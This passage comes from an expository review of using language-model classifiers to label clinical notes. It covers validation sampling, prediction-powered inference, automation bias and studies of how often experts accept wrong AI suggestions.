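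Such a limit offers little protection when relevant documents are rare. If 2 per cent of notes describe self-harm and the classifier misses them all, the elusion rate is 2 per cent and the classifier passes. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* recommends sampling accepted documents as well as rejected and unreviewed ones, which would expose this failure.

### Accurate labels and wrong conclusions

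A researcher usually wants labels to help answer a question, such as whether fewer cyclists wore helmets after King County repealed its helmet law. A very accurate classifier can still give the wrong answer if its errors are more common in one of the groups being compared. Suppose that half of cyclists wore helmets both before and after the repeal, and that the researcher has 2,000 notes from each period that show whether the cyclist wore one. The classifier labels all the earlier notes correctly, but a new style of note-taking leads it to label 100 unhelmeted patients in the later period as helmeted. Its accuracy across both periods is 97.5 per cent, yet helmet use appears to have risen from 50 to 55 per cent, a statistically significant increase.

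Baumann and colleagues measured how often labels from a language model lead to a wrong conclusion. Across their 37 labelling tasks, they tested 2,361 hypotheses, each about whether a label was more common in one group of texts than in another. They tested each hypothesis with human labels and then with labels from 18 language models. Labels from the best models led to the wrong conclusion in about 31 per cent of cases, and labels from the smallest models in about half. With GPT-4o's labels, the tests found a difference in 26 per cent of the cases where the human labels showed none, and missed 32 per cent of the differences that the human labels showed.

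A high F1 reduced the risk but did not remove it. On one task, labels with an F1 of 0.96 still led to wrong conclusions 16 per cent of the time. The models tested are now old, and newer ones should make fewer errors. The method also counts a conclusion as wrong whenever the two sets of labels give results on opposite sides of the significance threshold, even if the estimates are nearly the same. Wrong conclusions were most common close to that threshold, but they also occurred far from it.

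Researchers could often change a result by choosing a different model or prompt. Where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one in 94 per cent of cases, and in 70 per cent even with only the seven best models. An honest physician can run into a milder version of this problem by revising the prompt until the helmet figures look plausible. Finishing the prompt before looking at those figures guards against this.

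Baumann and colleagues also tested whether human labels could reduce these errors. Adding some human labels to the model's labels without any correction left false positives at 30 to 38 per cent. Using 100 human labels alone lowered them to about 10 per cent, though such a small sample misses many real differences. With 1,000 human labels alone, the overall rate of wrong conclusions was about 20 per cent, lower on average than with any method that used the model. A physician who needs a single statistic and can label 1,000 random notes may therefore not need a classifier.

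### Combining human and model labels

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small random sample of human labels to correct an estimate based on many model labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the formula, which in words is:

estimate = λ × (average model label on the unlabelled notes) + average of (human label − λ × model label) on the labelled notes

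Here a label is 1 if the note is in the category and 0 if not, and λ sets how much weight the model gets. With λ = 0 the estimate uses only the human labels. With λ = 1 it is the model's figure plus a correction for the model's average error.

Take the invented table of 200 notes from earlier as the labelled sample. The physician labelled 10 per cent of those notes "helmet" and the classifier 12 per cent, so the classifier's figure is 2 points too high. Suppose the classifier labels 11 per cent of another 10,000 notes "helmet". With λ = 1, the corrected estimate is 11 − 2, or 9 per cent, with a margin of error of about 2.8 points. The physician's labels alone give 10 per cent, with a margin of about 4.2 points. The physician would have to label about 430 notes to reach the smaller margin without the classifier.

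The correction works even if the model is badly biased, as long as the labelled notes are a random sample. It improves the estimate for the whole collection but doesn't show which individual labels are wrong, so it's useful for a statistic on helmet use and not for a self-harm alert.

The benefit depends on how closely the model's labels track the expert's. With a well-chosen λ, the method should in theory be at least as precise as the human labels alone, but in practice λ is an estimate. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports only a marginal improvement from the standard method in an experiment where the model's preferences correlated only weakly with people's. Baumann and colleagues found that two related methods kept false positives down but missed many more real differences than uncorrected labels did, by up to 60 percentage points.

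Other recent work makes the approach more practical. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides software, aimed at biomedical research, for calculating how many expert labels a study needs. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that using the model's probabilities for every category, instead of only its top choice, can affect the precision of the result. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most of these methods require the expert to choose the notes without regard to earlier results. Some newer methods allow the choice to depend on what the expert has already found, including one in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) for people auditing a model's labels. A tool that included such a method might let the Libretto researcher keep checking five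 cases at a time and still get a valid figure. For now, a domain expert would need a statistician to set up such a method.

### A sound test

A specialist can run a simpler test without a statistician:

1. Before writing the prompt, draw a random sample of notes and set it aside.
2. Decide which figure matters, such as recall for "no helmet", and how high it has to be.
3. Have two people label the sample independently, without seeing the model's answers, and settle their disagreements before running the classifier.
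4. Run the finished classifier on the sample once.
5. Report precision and recall for each category with confidence intervals, and break the results down by hospital, period and patient group.

An expert should fix the sample size in advance, because stopping as soon as the results look good will overestimate accuracy. To measure a recall of about 0.90 to within 10 percentage points, the physician needs about 35 true cases. If one note in ten belongs to the category, that means 350 random notes, or about six hours' work for each labeller at a minute per note. Measuring recall to within 5 points takes about 140 true cases, or 1,400 notes. If only 2 per cent of notes belong to the category, the same margins require 1,750 and 7,000 notes, so the physician would do better to sample accepted and rejected notes separately.

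Two labellers are necessary because one can drift without noticing. In the Irish lawsuit, one barrister was still marking 86 per cent of documents relevant when two colleagues had nearly run out of relevant ones. Pairs of barristers with the same briefing agreed on between 56 and 97 per cent of documents, depending on the review. Harbison and colleagues detected drift by giving each reviewer a tenth of their partner's documents, but the overlap did not prevent it. When two specialists agree on only 56 per cent of cases, the definition needs more work before anyone can say how accurate the classifier is.

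Breaking down the results by group also requires more notes. A sample of 200 from four hospitals has about 50 notes from each, and even if the classifier makes no mistakes on the sampled notes from one hospital, its error rate across all of that hospital's notes could be nearly 6 per cent. The physician may therefore want to sample extra notes from any group that is central to the study.

If the classifier fails the test, the physician can study its mistakes and revise the prompt, but the next test needs a fresh sample. The classifier also needs a new test on a fresh sample when the provider replaces the model with a new version, because the earlier result applies only to the old one.

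## Trust, reliance and automation bias

Testing a classifier on a fresh sample measures how often it is wrong, but not whether the expert reviewing its labels will notice the errors. The argument's fourth premise is that the expert will. Relevant studies measure different things under similar names. Some measure how much people say they trust a system, others measure how often people agree with it, and only some record whether people give up a right answer for a wrong one.

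### Trust and reliance

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, review decades of research on how people work with automatic systems. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as a physician acting on a classifier's labels.

Trust influences reliance but does not fully determine it. A physician who distrusts a helmet classifier may still accept its labels because 300 notes are waiting, while another who trusts it may still read every note because the study protocol requires it. Predicting reliance from a trust questionnaire would give the wrong result for both physicians.

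Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds the system's capabilities and "distrust" for trust that falls short of them. They also ask how specific trust is, meaning whether it differs between the parts of a system. In the earlier invented table of 200 notes, the classifier was right on 93.5 per cent of all notes, but on only 75 per cent of those it labelled "helmet". A physician who expects about 94 per cent accuracy from every label trusts the "helmet" label, the one that matters most, far too much, even though their trust in the classifier overall is well calibrated.

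### Misuse, disuse and algorithm aversion

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley introduced two terms that researchers still use: "misuse" for over-reliance on automation, and "disuse" for neglecting or underusing it. Lee and See give examples of both. When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

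Parasuraman and Riley write that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and that they often occur because designers fail to consider how rare the event is. Suppose 2 per cent of 10,000 emergency notes describe self-harm, and a classifier flags 95 per cent of these and 5 per cent of the others. It raises 190 correct alerts and 490 false ones. A nurse who learns that most alerts are false may start to ignore the correct ones too.

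Over-reliance has a narrower meaning here than misuse. It means accepting wrong output that the person could have recognised as wrong.

Algorithm aversion is a kind of disuse. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) use the term in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* for people's reluctance to use an algorithm after learning that it is imperfect, even if it makes better forecasts than they do. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, most people chose the algorithm when they knew nothing about its performance, but many more chose human forecasts after seeing it make mistakes. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) argue in *Algorithm appreciation* that people often prefer algorithmic to human judgement, citing how widely people rely on algorithms in everyday products such as search engines and spell-checkers.

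### Automation bias, complacency and anchoring

People over-rely on AI partly because of automation bias, in which automated output replaces their own search for evidence. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that this bias causes. In an error of commission, a person adopts a wrong output, as when a physician accepts the label "helmet" for a note that says "helmet ns". In an error of omission, a person misses something because the system did not flag it. For example, a nurse who reads only the notes that a self-harm classifier has flagged will miss every case the classifier misses. Errors of omission are harder to study because there is no wrong suggestion for researchers to see someone accept.

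Complacency usually means monitoring a system too little because it has worked well so far. It concerns attention, while automation bias concerns how much weight a person gives the system's output. A complacent physician clicks "accept" without opening the note, while one with automation bias may open it, see "helmet ns", and assume the classifier has interpreted it correctly. Making people open the note would therefore help the first physician much more than the second. Parasuraman and Riley list workload and the automation's reliability among the factors that affect monitoring.

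Anchoring, the pull of a first suggestion on a later judgement, can affect even people who reject the suggestion. For numerical judgements, researchers measure the pull of advice with a quantity called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a physician estimates a 40 per cent chance that a patient wore a helmet, sees the classifier's estimate of 90 per cent, and settles on 60 per cent. The weight of advice is (60 − 40)/(90 − 40), or 0.4. A weight of 0 means the physician ignored the advice, and 1 means the physician adopted it completely.

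Moving towards advice can be reasonable. If two estimates are independent and equally good, it makes sense to meet halfway, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved only about 30 per cent of the way on average, which suggests that they often give advice too little weight. Moving towards advice becomes a bias when people give it more weight than it deserves, for instance when bad advice moves them as much as good advice. When physicians choose between fixed labels, they either switch or do not, so the labels don't show when advice has only weakened a physician's confidence.

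### Two hard cases

Suppose a nurse mishears the ambulance crew and writes "helmeted" in a note about a patient who wore no helmet. The classifier labels the note "helmet" and the physician agrees. The physician has relied on a wrong label, but this is not over-reliance, because reading the note more closely would not have revealed the error.

Whether the physician over-relied is less clear if the ambulance report says "no helmet" and is two clicks away. Whether they could have recognised the error then depends on which records a reviewer is supposed to consult and how much time they have. Taken literally, the definition awkwardly implies that reviewers would hardly ever over-rely at a hospital that allows five seconds per note, because they could not catch most errors in that time. The fault would lie with the hospital. Parasuraman and Riley call this automation abuse, where designers and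 managers automate a task without due regard for how it affects human performance.

The other hard case is an expert who always follows a classifier that is more accurate than they are. Suppose the classifier labels 95 of 100 notes correctly and the physician, working alone, labels 85 correctly. They disagree on 16 notes, and the classifier is right on 13 of these and the physician on three. By always following the classifier, the physician gains 13 correct labels and loses three.

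If nothing in the notes shows which three labels are wrong, following the classifier every time is the best policy, and it would be unfair to call that over-reliance. If all three notes say "helmet ns", the physician could have caught the errors, so accepting those labels was over-reliance, even though always following the classifier is still better than working alone. In both cases, the physician does nothing to make the labels more accurate. A physician who never disagrees with the classifier will also fail to notice if the provider replaces the model and accuracy drops.

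### How to measure over-reliance

To measure over-reliance, a researcher needs three answers for each case: the expert's answer before seeing the classifier's, the classifier's answer, and the expert's final answer. The table gives invented results for two reviewers who judge whether each of 100 notes describes self-harm. To keep the comparison simple, both reviewers give the same first answers.

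| First answer | Classifier's answer | Notes | Final answer right: reviewer A | Final answer right: reviewer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Wrong | Right | 12 | 9 | 12 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 88 | 94 |

The second row shows over-reliance. Reviewer A had the right answer on ten notes where the classifier was wrong, and gave it up on four of them:

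rate of right answers overturned by wrong advice = 4/10 = 40 per cent

The third row shows the opposite failing. On 12 notes the classifier could have corrected reviewer A, who refused its advice on three:

rate of right advice refused = 3/12 = 25 per cent

Both rates are zero for reviewer B, who accepted the classifier's answer whenever it would have corrected a mistake and never replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

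Reviewers A and B agree with the classifier equally often, so their rate of agreement does not distinguish them. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, mention a "reliance rate" from earlier research that divides the number of times people agreed with a system by the number of decisions they made. Reviewer A's final answer matches the classifier's on 90 notes, 81 where the classifier was right and nine where it was wrong. Reviewer B's also matches on 90, with 84 right and six wrong. Most of this agreement comes from the 72 notes that both reviewers would have labelled correctly without help. A more accurate classifier would raise the rate even if the reviewers were no more inclined to defer to it.

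The choice of denominator can also mislead. Reviewer A's four overturned answers are 40 per cent of the cases in which the reviewer was right at first and the advice was wrong, but only 4 per cent of all cases. Rosbach and colleagues use all cases as the denominator. They had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate on the screen. They counted an answer as right if it fell on the correct side of 25 per cent, a threshold that matters for DNA sequencing. Wrong advice overturned a right answer in about 7 per cent of all assisted assessments, so the rate must have been higher among cases in which the expert was right at first and the advice was wrong.

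Even the better measure is imperfect:

- It leaves out the notes that both the reviewer and the classifier got wrong at first. The reviewer might have caught some of these on a second look, but the classifier's agreement removed the reason to take one.
- It counts reasonable deference as over-reliance. In the second hard case, the three lost labels would count against the physician even if nothing in the notes gave the errors away.
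- It is imprecise when the classifier makes few errors. Reviewer A's 40 per cent comes from ten notes, so the 95 per cent interval runs from 12 to 74 per cent.
- People sometimes change their minds without any advice. A researcher who leaves two weeks between the answers should have a comparison group answer twice unaided.

Recording the first answer immediately before the advice avoids the last problem but may make people defend what they have just said. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) used this method with 23 experienced quiz players in *AI, Take the Wheel*. Each team agreed on an answer, saw the answers of two AI teammates with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave its final answer. Teams were more likely to reject correct advice (under-reliance) than to give up a correct answer for a wrong one. The rate of under-reliance rose to 64.5 per cent when one AI teammate had backed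 the team's wrong answer.

Either method also changes the task. In ordinary review, the expert sees the label first and may never form an independent answer. A study that asks for that answer may therefore find less over-reliance than occurs in practice.

### Control makes people more willing to use an algorithm

An expert who has spent a week refining a prompt may find it hard to believe that the resulting labels are wrong. If helping to build a classifier makes experts trust it too much, it also makes them worse at reviewing its labels.

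The strongest evidence that control increases acceptance comes from Dietvorst and colleagues. They asked people to use nine facts about a high-school student to predict the student's rank on a mathematics test. Participants earned more money for better predictions. They could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, and the researchers told them the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. If they chose the model, some participants had to use its forecasts unchanged, while others could modify them within limits. The table shows how many chose the model in the first two studies, which had 288 and 816 participants.

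| Permitted changes to the model's forecasts | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Up to 10 percentiles each | 76% | 71% |
| Up to 5 percentiles each | Not tested | 71% |
| Up to 2 percentiles each | Not tested | 68% |
| Any change, but to only 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | Not tested |

A third study, with 818 participants, looked at what people did after they had used the model and learned how far off the forecasts had been. Among those who had been able to adjust the model's forecasts in the first round, 30 per cent chose to use them unchanged in the second, compared with 12 per cent of those who had not. Having had some control made people more willing to give it up, which is worrying if experts are meant to keep checking a classifier they have helped to build. But the comparison is not quite even, because the people who could not adjust the forecasts made none of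 their own in the first round, so they never found out how inaccurate those would have been.

None of this was over-reliance, because the model's forecasts were more accurate than the participants' own. In the second round of the third study, people who used only their own forecasts were off by 24.5 percentiles on average, compared with 18.2 for those who used the model's forecasts unchanged. Those who could adjust the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles did about as well as the model (17.9), and those who could adjust them freely did worse (20.3).

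More troublingly, the amount of control hardly mattered. The option to change forecasts by 2 percentiles attracted nearly as many people as the option to change them by 10, although a change of 2 can do little to correct a model that is off by 17.5. If having a say is enough to make people accept an algorithm, a physician who has edited one sentence of a prompt might become more willing to accept the model's labels whether or not the edit improved them. Dietvorst and colleagues did not test this with a bad model, and they suspect that people might reject one that was far less accurate. In a further study, the option to make small changes also made people more willing to use another person's forecasts, raising the share who chose them from 21 to 41 per cent, compared with a rise from 46 to 69 per cent for the algorithm's forecasts.

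Participants in these studies adjusted single forecasts but could not influence the model. Two other studies come closer to steering. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) describes an experiment with software that recommended research papers. People who could adjust how it weighted its sources considered the same recommendations more relevant, and they tended to accept recommendations right after making an adjustment. The 16 people who tested Promptimizer for Wang and colleagues considered their own changes more effective than the automatic ones, but the final test showed no such advantage.

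### Correcting errors can lower trust

Steering also means seeing many mistakes, which could have the opposite effect. In their 2020 experiment, Honeycutt and colleagues showed 153 crowdworkers 90 photographs in three rounds. A program had supposedly drawn a box around every human face. The researchers had actually drawn the boxes themselves, with mistakes in 18 of the photographs. One group only marked each result as right or wrong. The other also corrected the mistakes by deleting and drawing boxes, and believed that the program learned from these corrections between rounds.

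Honeycutt and colleagues expected people to trust the program more if it appeared to improve in response to their corrections, and less if it did not. Studies of human teams had similarly found that trust rose when a leader took people's views into account and fell when the leader ignored them. Instead, the people who made corrections trusted the program less and thought it less accurate, whether its accuracy rose from 70 to 90 per cent, stayed at 80 or fell from 90 to 70. The effect was modest, with corrections explaining about 5 per cent of the variation in trust scores, which were based on three statements such as "The system performs reliably". The researchers suggest that correcting an error makes it more memorable because it takes effort.

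Later experiments weaken this result. In the 2020 study, the people who made corrections were also the only ones who believed that the program was learning. Honeycutt and colleagues separated these two factors in the first of three experiments published in 2026, by adding two new groups to some of the old data, for a total of 107 people. Neither making corrections nor believing that the program was learning had a significant effect on trust. However, people who made corrections thought that the program had got worse over time, although its accuracy had stayed the same.

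The other two experiments used text classification, which is much closer to sorting emergency notes. The participants were 144 crowdworkers in one experiment and 94 computer science students in the other. They read 45 passages that a simple classifier had labelled as coming from a history or a computer science textbook. The classifier was right 80 per cent of the time and displayed the five words that had contributed most to each label. Some participants gave no feedback, some corrected the labels and rated the words, and some also chose better words. The level of feedback had no significant effect on participants' trust or on how accurate they thought the classifier was.

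However, participants in every group came to believe that the classifier was getting more accurate when it was not, including people who had no reason to think it was learning. The students saw the passages in varying order, so the order cannot explain their result. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that the displayed words may have led people to adopt the classifier's way of reasoning. If so, showing experts why a classifier chose a label could raise their trust without helping them judge its accuracy, which would be a reason not to treat higher trust as evidence that a transparent tool is working well. Karayanni and colleagues did not measure trust when they evaluated StructEase, so whether it has this effect is unknown.

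### Experts and the classifiers they build

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. Dietvorst and colleagues measured whether people chose to use a model, and in the first two studies people chose before seeing any of its forecasts. Honeycutt and colleagues measured attitudes after people had inspected one mistake after another. An expert who builds a classifier both decides whether to use it and inspects its mistakes, so the effect on trust may depend on which notes the tool shows. A tool that selects the notes the model is least certain about, as StructEase does, will show the physician an unusually large share of mistakes. By contrast, the Libretto user revised a prompt until it gave five right answers in a row, and ended the session there.

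None of these experiments measured whether experts over-rely on classifiers they have built themselves. Experts may also miss errors for reasons other than trust. A physician who forgot to explain "ns" in the prompt may overlook it again when reviewing the labels, because the same person is doing both tasks. But if the physician struggled for an hour to get the classifier to handle "ns", they will know to check how it was labeled.

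An experiment could separate these effects. Physicians would first build a helmet classifier and then label a set of new notes on their own. Later, they would all review the same labels for those notes, errors included, but half would believe the labels came from their own classifier and half from a colleague's. If the first half more often changed a correct answer to match a wrong label, authorship itself would be making them less careful. Another group would review their own classifiers' real output, to show whether the physicians' blind spots or their knowledge of the classifier's weaknesses mattered more.

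## How often experts accept wrong AI output

Researchers have mostly studied over-reliance in diagnosis, image reading and data extraction, and rarely in the review of a classifier's labels. Their results vary widely. In one experiment, experts changed fewer than 2 per cent of their right answers to wrong ones. In another, even very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the scans for which an AI had suggested the wrong category. The variation comes partly from real differences between people and tasks, and partly from how researchers measured over-reliance.

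### Wrong advice in diagnosis

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports the clearest test of whether training protects physicians from accepting wrong AI output. The trial ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

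Physicians given error-free AI recommendations averaged 84.9 per cent for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 per cent for those given flawed ones. The first group's top diagnosis was correct in 90.5 per cent of cases, compared with 76.1 per cent for the second group.

The averages understate the effect of the errors because both groups received sound advice on three of the cases. If the groups did equally well on those three, the second group's top choice was right in about 62 per cent of the cases with planted errors, 29 percentage points below the first group. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read a wrong recommendation was probably larger.

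However, nobody in the trial worked without AI. Good advice may have helped the first group do better than they would have alone. If so, part of the gap exists because the second group didn't get that help. The trial therefore can't show how often physicians abandoned a correct answer.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, did record first answers. They had 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries answer 16 questions each, then showed them the answer of an AI assistant called CORA, with its sources, and let them change their minds. The errors were CORA's own. The published counts are enough to fill in the kind of table needed to measure over-reliance:

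| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |
| Total | | 736 | 608 |

CORA raised the physicians' accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. But when a physician's first answer was correct and CORA was wrong, the physician abandoned it in 17 of 48 cases, or 35 per cent. Physicians also rejected correct advice in 61 of 171 cases, or 36 per cent.

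CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5 per cent). The physicians corrected 31 of its 92 errors but changed 67 of its right answers to wrong ones, so they would have done better by always adopting its answer. Their involvement lowered accuracy mainly because they relied on CORA too little.

The physicians also judged whether CORA's sources supported its answer. When CORA was wrong and they judged that none of its sources supported its answer, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they judged that at least one source supported the wrong answer, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. This doesn't prove that the sources misled them, because a physician already leaning toward CORA's answer may be more likely to think a source supports it. A classifier's label can come with similar false support. For example, a tool that highlights the word "helmet" in "helmet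 ns" appears to have found evidence for the label "helmet".

CORA ran on Llama 4 Scout, which is much weaker than the best current models. A better model would make fewer errors, but the remaining errors might be harder to spot.

### Labels that the results contradict

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians notice that an AI's classifications are wrong when patients' outcomes don't match them. The 223 participants, who said they worked as doctors, each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease and decided whether to give each one an experimental drug. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity, but the labels were meaningless. After each decision, the participant learned whether the patient had recovered.

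In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it, whatever their label. In the second, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70 per cent recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | "High sensitivity" | "Low sensitivity" | Right answer |
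|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: share of patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' own decisions made the labels look right. They treated more of the "high sensitivity" patients, so about 65 per cent of that group would have recovered, compared with 48 per cent of the other group. A typical participant left only about three "high sensitivity" patients untreated, too few for a comparison. The mistake is harder to excuse in the second experiment, where a typical participant left about 19 "low sensitivity" patients untreated and would have seen about 13 of them recover anyway, yet still rated the drug as moderately effective.

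Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to a classification system can be sensible for someone who knows nothing about the disease. The participants also had no reason to think the AI was untested. Unlike the study's task, real patients come with histories that a physician can check, and helmet labels come with a note that the physician can compare them with.

The first experiment still illustrates the risk of checking only the notes under one label, because the label then determines what evidence the person sees.

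### Experience

The standard reference on how experience affects reliance on AI is a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. Twelve of 40 suggestions were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were right 20 per cent of the time, moderately experienced ones 25 per cent and very experienced ones 46 per cent. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) cautions that evidence of this kind comes from single or limited studies and does not establish how large the effect is.

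*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), a newer simulation, found a sharper divide. Twenty radiology residents assessed 15 invented breast-imaging cases from written reports instead of scans, which makes the task more like reviewing emergency notes. Each report came with an AI's estimate of the risk of cancer, and about half of the estimates were deliberately wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points.

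Residents in their first three years recommended the right next step, such as a biopsy, in 77.3 per cent of cases when the AI's estimates were right, but in only 45.3 per cent when they were wrong. In malignant cases, where the wrong estimates were too low, the figure fell from 92 to 48 per cent. Residents in their fourth or fifth year, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, did almost equally well with right and wrong estimates (90.7 and 89.3 per cent). They also recognised the wrong estimates. Their median confidence in the AI, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 5 to 1 when it was wrong, while the junior residents' fell only from 4 to 3.

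There were only ten residents in each group, and as in the Pakistani trial, nobody worked without AI. Some of the junior residents' errors may not have been due to over-reliance. Even when the AI's estimates were correct, these residents put only 57 per cent of cases in the right diagnostic category, so they may often have been unable to tell that an estimate was wrong. The cause makes little difference to a hospital, because the error reaches the patient either way.

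Experience had a more modest effect among the 28 pathology experts whom Rosbach and colleagues studied. Their reliance on the AI, measured with a version of the weight of advice that runs from 0 to 1, averaged 0.51 and fell by about 0.06 with each step up in experience, from under five years to over 15. Only two of the experts had under five years' experience, so this result is weak evidence about beginners.

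These differences seem to depend on practice at the particular judgement, and seniority alone does not explain them. The participants in the drug experiments had more than ten years of professional experience on average, but it did not help them with a disease that nobody had ever seen. An emergency physician deciding whether a note describes a helmeted patient is like the senior residents, while a research assistant who is still learning the study's definition is more like the junior ones.

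### Time pressure

Rosbach and colleagues also tested experts under time pressure. The experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, with a ten-second countdown on the screen for half of them. The AI was a real program that did well on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

The countdown did not change how often a wrong AI estimate overturned an expert's right answer, which happened in 19 of 280 assessments both with and without it. But in those cases, the experts' final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it. Their reliance on the AI also rose, from 0.48 to 0.54.

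Nineteen cases per condition are too few to rule out a change in frequency. A countdown is also an odd way to imitate clinical work, where the pressure comes from the number of cases, as Rosbach and colleagues point out. Some of the earlier studies they cite found more reliance on automation under time pressure, and others found less.

The comparison is also harder because the physicians chose between fixed labels, such as "helmet". A pathologist in a hurry can move an estimate 5 points closer to the AI's, but a physician's stronger reliance on the AI would be visible only if it changed the label.

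The AI still helped experts under time pressure. The countdown raised their average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points without the AI, but only from 11.7 to 12.2 points with it. Yet when experts followed the AI across the 25 per cent threshold for DNA sequencing, 38 of their 67 changes were from right to wrong. An AI can therefore make estimates more accurate on average while making the resulting decisions slightly worse.

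### The effort of correcting, attitudes and bonuses

The experiment that most resembles reviewing a classifier's output used members of the public. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse-gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the suggested figures themselves and modelled the errors on those of real language models. Each worker saw ten tables, each with a suggested figure, and marked the figure as correct or incorrect. For each worker, the first three suggestions were either all correct or all incorrect. The researchers scored only the other seven, four of which were incorrect.

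Half of the workers had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's, while the other half only had to click "incorrect". As expected, those who had to enter a figure made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. But they also rejected fewer right ones, so their accuracy was no lower, at 68 per cent compared with 66 per cent for the other group. That difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors. The extra work seems to have discouraged careless rejections as well as justified ones.

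A physician can correct a helmet label by clicking on another label, which takes no more effort than rejecting the original. Correcting may take more effort in tools that learn from corrections, because many of them also ask for a reason. Reasons are valuable when the expert is building the classifier, but if every correction requires a sentence explaining it, a physician with 200 labels still to review has a motive to accept doubtful ones.

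Workers' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Beck and colleagues had surveyed 1,230 of the workers at least a week before the task. Those who were sceptical of AI and automation caught more errors and were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct figures. Whether sceptics are more accurate depends on how many of the AI's suggestions are wrong. In a hypothetical case, a sceptic catches 70 per cent of errors and wrongly rejects 15 per cent of correct labels, while an enthusiast catches 60 per cent and wrongly rejects 8 per cent. The sceptic is more accurate (76 per cent against 74) if four in every seven labels are wrong, but the enthusiast is more accurate (90 per cent against 84) if only one in 20 is wrong. A hospital with a good classifier therefore can't simply recruit sceptics.

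Vinas and colleagues, by contrast, found that neither attitudes to AI nor the perceived reliability of the classification affected how physicians treated their patients. They measured attitudes only in the first experiment, with 105 people, so they could have missed a small effect. Beliefs about AI may also matter less when people have no independent way to check a label.

A bonus of 75 pence for the most accurate tenth of workers had no meaningful effect. It may have been too small or too hard to win, but Beck and colleagues suggest that the workers were already trying and were limited by the task's difficulty. The correction rates fit this explanation. Workers corrected 82 per cent of misspelt figures, such as those with two digits swapped, and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong row or column, but only 31 per cent of errors that required understanding the rules for what counted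 as a valid figure.

A similar pattern would be worrying for classifiers. If a classifier assigns the label "helmet" to a note that says "w/o helmet", anyone who reads the note will catch the error. But if the note says "helmet fell off", only someone with the study's definition in mind can judge whether the label is right. A physician who wrote that definition should do much better than a worker who learned the rules from three tutorial screens, but even experts reinterpret their own criteria as they work.

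### Studies that found little over-reliance

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest contrary evidence from a working hospital, a Chinese trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists. A chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist, then wrote a report with a history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. Specialists looked at the report for about 15 seconds, and their consultations were 28.7 per cent shorter than those with patients who had not used the chatbot.

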